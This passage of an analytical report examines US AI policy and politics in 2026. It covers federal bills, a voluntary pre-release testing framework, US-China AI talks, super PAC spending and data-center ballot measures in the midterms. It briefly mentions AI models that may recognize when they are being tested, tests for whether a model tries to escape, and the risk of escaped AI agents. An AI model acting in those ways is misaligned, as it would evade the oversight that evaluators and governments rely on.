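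On the day Sanders announced his ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the Republican defending New York's 17th district, introduced a less restrictive bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, though Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. The bill's title and date suggest it was a response to the summer's hacking incidents. It might prevent some careless mistakes by ordinary businesses, but it wouldn't restrain a frontier company determined to move faster.

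Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory evaluation in September 2025, a year before the warnings. Under their bill, before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about it, including its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The department would then draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, an institute that has warned about superintelligence for many years, praises the bill as forward-looking. Conservatives and liberals in the Engagious focus groups both accepted six policies, including testing by the Department of Energy.

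Before September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for displaced workers, which responds more to fear of unemployment than to fear of extinction. Of the federal proposals, it probably best matches what voters told reporters.

### The Trump administration

In June 2026, three months before he called the fear of AI a hoax, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It was his first major action on the subject that year. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, so a company could lawfully refuse.

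In practice, refusing might be unwise. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this combination licensing in all but name.

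This gave the administration more immediate power over frontier AI than any state had. Early access could reveal whether a model helps people make a pathogen or tries to escape from a test. But 30 days is a short time to evaluate a model that may recognize when it is being tested, and inspection just before release comes too late for danger that arises inside the company, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not easily judge how thorough the tests were.

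Public fear probably did not cause these steps, which came before the July attack and the September warnings. The administration's choice of export controls suggests it was thinking about national security. Trump had also tried to weaken state regulation in December 2025, when he signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

The White House meeting with AI executives was planned for September 29, a week after Trump's hoax remark, when he could hardly avoid the subject. The public warnings probably helped bring it about, since Dario Amodei, one of the executives Trump planned to meet, had written one of them. But any promises the executives made there would be voluntary unless Congress or an agency turned them into rules, and they could lobby Trump as easily as he could press them.

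When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Sanders urged him and the U.S. president to ban superintelligence, and Khanna asked for an agreement on inspections and safety standards. The governments agreed only to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not stop either country from building such an agent.

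Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), AI should stay "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

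Trump and Xi both have reasons to want human control that are unrelated to voters. Neither would want a machine to start a war by mistake, and Xi doesn't face American elections. Roll Call quoted Trump's opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI alongside his statement to the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." A president who believes that could easily accept a hotline but would find it much harder to agree to limits on the AI race.

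## Campaign money and election results: what happened when AI was on the ballot

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after a network funded by AI investors and executives spent more than $8.1 million against him. But his loss is hard to interpret because a rival network with money from Anthropic spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in 40 of 41 local contests sided against data centers, but there is little evidence that AI decided who won the seats.

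### Why Bores lost

Bores came second in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The donors who opposed him kept him out of Congress, but the Democrat who beat him, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and talked about the danger of superintelligence. Someone who feared superintelligence could reasonably have voted for either man, so the result doesn't show that Democrats there rejected AI regulation.

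One explanation is that the attacks worked, since $8.1 million is a huge sum for a House primary. They could have worked even though his side spent more, because a voter who has seen ten ads praising a candidate learns little from the eleventh, and attacks may be easier to remember than praise. Super PAC ads also often avoid the subject their donors care about, so the attacks could have turned voters against Bores without changing anyone's opinion of his AI law.

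Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate. He once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring incumbent, which probably helped him with loyal local Democrats. The support for Bores may also have backfired, because some people who distrust AI companies would dislike seeing so much money from one of them behind a candidate. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have needed to interview the same voters before and after the ads ran.

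The primary took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so it is a poor guide to how Bores would have done once the risk of extinction was in the headlines. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has also worked on AI laws, won a House seat in November with help from the network that had supported Bores.

After his defeat, Bores founded Who Decides, an advocacy group that tries to influence how Democrats respond to AI. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the group organizes supporters but doesn't spend money on candidates. Gage places it among groups that see control of AI, more than the technology itself, as the main problem.

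### Who paid for the super PACs

Most of the money came through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. The table lists the main networks, with their general election records as Gage reports them.

| Network | Main supporters | Aim | Record in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
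| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, and unions of teachers and professors | Making AI money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | The same | All six candidates it opposed lost |

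(This Public First is a different organization from the polling firm that surveyed Americans for Politico in September.)

Groups that wanted more AI regulation outspent those that wanted less, although people often describe AI money as industry money against regulation. Gage puts the totals at $44.4 million and $27.9 million, or $72.3 million combined. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers may classify some groups differently. The Bores primary accounted for nearly a third of the money on either count.

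Much of the money supporting regulation also came from an AI company. Anthropic had donated $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm before the primary, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, and $40 million by November. A company might spend money this way because it fears its own technology or because it expects strict rules to burden smaller competitors more than itself, and the donations alone can't show which motive mattered more.

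Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it started in August 2025, and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although the company's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general-election race, and she lost. Candidates it backed also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. These losses look very bad for the group, but party could also have affected them. Because candidates from both parties received money from both sides of the AI debate, we can compare the effect of AI money with the effect of party. The table counts the candidates Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's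 safe seats.

| Network supporting the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. Public First won five of its nine races and the other network won one of four, mainly because Public First supported more Democrats in a Democratic year. One of its four Democrats, Wiener, ran in San Francisco, where Republicans have little chance. Thirteen candidates are too few to rule out a modest effect from the money in either direction.

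In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's candidate, the Republican Scott Singer. Gage doesn't include this among the network's competitive races, although Public First evidently thought the seat was worth contesting.

The two groups that opposed candidates seem to have done best. Gage puts their record at 11 for 11, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so 10 candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The wave is unlikely to explain his defeat, so his race is better evidence that the groups' opposition mattered. But it is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

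Win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Supporting a candidate who will win regardless doesn't change the result, but it may make the new member of Congress more willing to listen to the group. The spending against Bores may also have discouraged other politicians from proposing AI laws, an effect that win rates don't capture.

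### The results of November 3

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. By the morning after the election, they had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). Their House gains later passed 40 seats. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

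In Michigan, Mike Rogers lost the Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, who had promised to pause frontier AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Voters who merely wanted AI to slow down could have chosen Rogers, who had also called for slower development and wanted a one-year halt to new data centers in the state. The result therefore doesn't clearly show opposition to superintelligence, though it is probably the most tempting one to read that way. Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favors AI development, spent about $1 million to help Rogers despite his call for a slowdown, perhaps because El-Sayed wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

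In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won one of the most surprising victories of the night. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), her ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about the cost of living. Because the ads also attacked Graham over Trump and prices, voters they persuaded may not have been thinking mainly of AI.

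Ohio's Senate race was similar. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Ohio, Texas and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the defeated Texas governor, and Josh Shapiro, who won another term in Pennsylvania, had both become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Their opposite results suggest that party mattered more than their shift on data centers.

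Georgia's Senate race is a rough test of whether voters were concerned about frontier AI specifically. Jon Ossoff was seeking reelection after calling for inspectors in frontier labs and an AI treaty. If those proposals attracted voters, he should have done better than the Democrat running for governor on the same ballot, who took a hard line on data centers. But a better result could also reflect his incumbency, since incumbents often run ahead of their party for reasons unrelated to their recent proposals.

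### Local votes on data centers

The 41 local data center measures let people vote on the issue without also choosing a party. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement that would have applied to data centers and other developments. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC as saying that all 41, spread across 10 states, would restrict construction, but this is wrong about the 13 that would have supported or helped it.

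Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, together about two-thirds of the total. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. That limit is far below the average of nearly 400 megawatts for the large projects pending in New York. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright.

Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Some measures in Illinois were only advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

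The places that voted are not a random sample of American towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody has proposed a building or because opponents are already organized, and both make a "no" vote more likely. Still, national polls had found around 70% opposition, so the feeling is widespread even if the votes probably exaggerate it.

The data center votes are much weaker evidence of fear of extinction. Trapnell lists voters' worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stressed anger over utility costs and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years. Some people may have voted against AI itself, as Bores believes, but the ballot questions were only about data centers.

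### What voters said about their reasons

Surveys taken around the election appear to disagree wildly about how much AI mattered.

| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% |
| Cygnal poll, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |
| NBC News exit poll | Whether AI data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | Yes, 56% |

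The first two figures show how many people put AI or data centers first, while the exit poll let people call any number of things major factors. The polls are compatible, since a person who voted because of grocery prices could also call data centers a major factor, particularly if she blamed them for her electricity bill. Before the election, too, AI's share of answers was much higher in polls that let people name more issues.

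The 56% figure is also easy to overstate. According to the subheading of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a majority called data centers "a top issue," but many voters could call something a major factor without ranking it near the top. Gage describes the 56% as about "AI and data centers," while Reason mentions only data centers. If the question was about data centers, the figure is weak evidence of how many people voted out of fear of superintelligence.

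CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is weak confirmation, since the television networks have traditionally shared the same exit poll. Large majorities opposed having a data center in their community, and most of the voters who opposed one voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

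That pattern could appear even if data centers changed no votes. Suppose 75% of voters opposed data centers and 54% of all voters chose Democrats. If the two were unrelated, 54% of the opponents, a majority, would still have voted for Democrats. A more useful analysis would compare opponents and supporters of data centers who belonged to the same party and had voted the same way in 2024.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, reported that inflation and the cost of living motivated people most, and that health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also influenced their votes. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that voters preferred the progressive position on AI by double digits, as they did on costs, health care, corruption, the war and immigration.

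A poll for Climate Power, an environmental group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The group has an interest in telling Democrats that the issue helps them. The figure is plausible, but exit polls showed that voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026). The advantage on data centers could result from that general preference, since people who have already decided to vote for a party tend to trust it on other subjects.

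### Did AI help the Democrats win?

Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer thinks AI didn't decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Newsweek reported that opposition to data centers was one of the most discussed topics of the campaign. Both can be true, because candidates can talk about a topic constantly without changing many votes.

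Some writers disagree and give AI some credit for the Democratic victory. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed it at least partly to Democrats' use of growing anxiety about AI and technology.

Christian Britschgi made the fullest case in Reason, arguing that voters had turned against data centers remarkably quickly, that their main complaint was electricity prices, and that their main concern overall was the cost of living. On this view, the 3% who put data centers first account for only a small part of the effect, because anger at data centers fed a broader anger about prices. He added that Trump was perhaps the only national politician who praised data centers.

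This may well be partly right, but it makes the claim hard to test. Prices had been rising for many reasons, and if every vote about the cost of living counts as partly a vote about data centers, almost any result would support Britschgi. He admits it would be silly to credit the Democrats' large margins to a single issue when Trump was unpopular on nearly everything. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) found that most voters seemed exhausted by the president. CBS News (2026) reported that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats.

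Britschgi also mentions an analysis posted on X that counts against his own view. It found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less to distinguish them. Democrats may also have used these ads mostly in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway. The analysis doesn't show that the ads lost votes, but it weakens the claim that they won many.

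Newsweek went further, claiming that the lawmakers most in favor of speeding up AI were the most likely to lose. It had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated (87%) were "boosters." But it didn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which is needed to test the claim. If 70% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 of them about one time in eight. Newsweek's Senate figure also gives two of five as 60%, when two of five is 40%.

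### What would show that AI won votes

A candidate who talks about AI and wins might have won by the same margin without mentioning it. To judge whether the issue helped her, we need to compare her result with that of a similar candidate in a similar place who said nothing about it.

Suppose a Democrat who campaigned against superintelligence received 53% in a district where the party got 46% in 2024, a gain of 7 points. If Democrats in comparable districts also gained 7 points without mentioning AI, there is no sign that her message helped. If they gained 5 points, her message might explain the other 2, or she might have been a better candidate or had a weaker opponent. Dozens of such comparisons would give a more convincing estimate, because differences in candidates and opponents should partly cancel out.

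The pairs would be hard to find in 2026. Democrats ran ads against data centers or technology companies in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, roughly a quarter of the total. The races without such ads were presumably often for safe seats, which make poor comparisons. Even the Democrats' surprising win in Kansas doesn't count as a race without AI, because Tomorrow Together had opposed the Republican senator there.

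Ohio may offer a better test. Brown also ran for the Senate in 2024 and lost, so researchers could compare his vote in the same towns two years apart. If he gained clearly more in places like Piqua and Conneaut than in similar towns with no data center dispute, the issue probably helped him. The comparison wouldn't show whether voters were worried about their electricity bills or about AI's danger to humanity.

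A campaign could separate the two with an experiment. It could randomly assign neighborhoods to get an ad about superintelligence, an ad about data centers, or neither, and then compare the votes. Random assignment would remove the bias that comes from candidates picking the message they expect to work.

### How the result could change AI policy anyway

Hashim thinks the election may decide the future of AI, even though the issue didn't determine who won. Writing the morning after, he expected Democrats to end up with as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave them needing only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He predicted that Congress would pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim hopes that defeat will change the president's mind, but this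 is the least certain part of the forecast.

Lawmakers will also act on what they believe won them their elections, whether or not they are right. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. If members of Congress believe that Leading the Future's money no longer frightens voters away from a candidate, they may be bolder than they were after Bores lost. The network says it is committed to several elections and will be back in 2028.

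The quickest effect may come through data centers. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. If that happened, voters worried mostly about their electricity bills could slow frontier AI more than any law yet passed out of fear of extinction.
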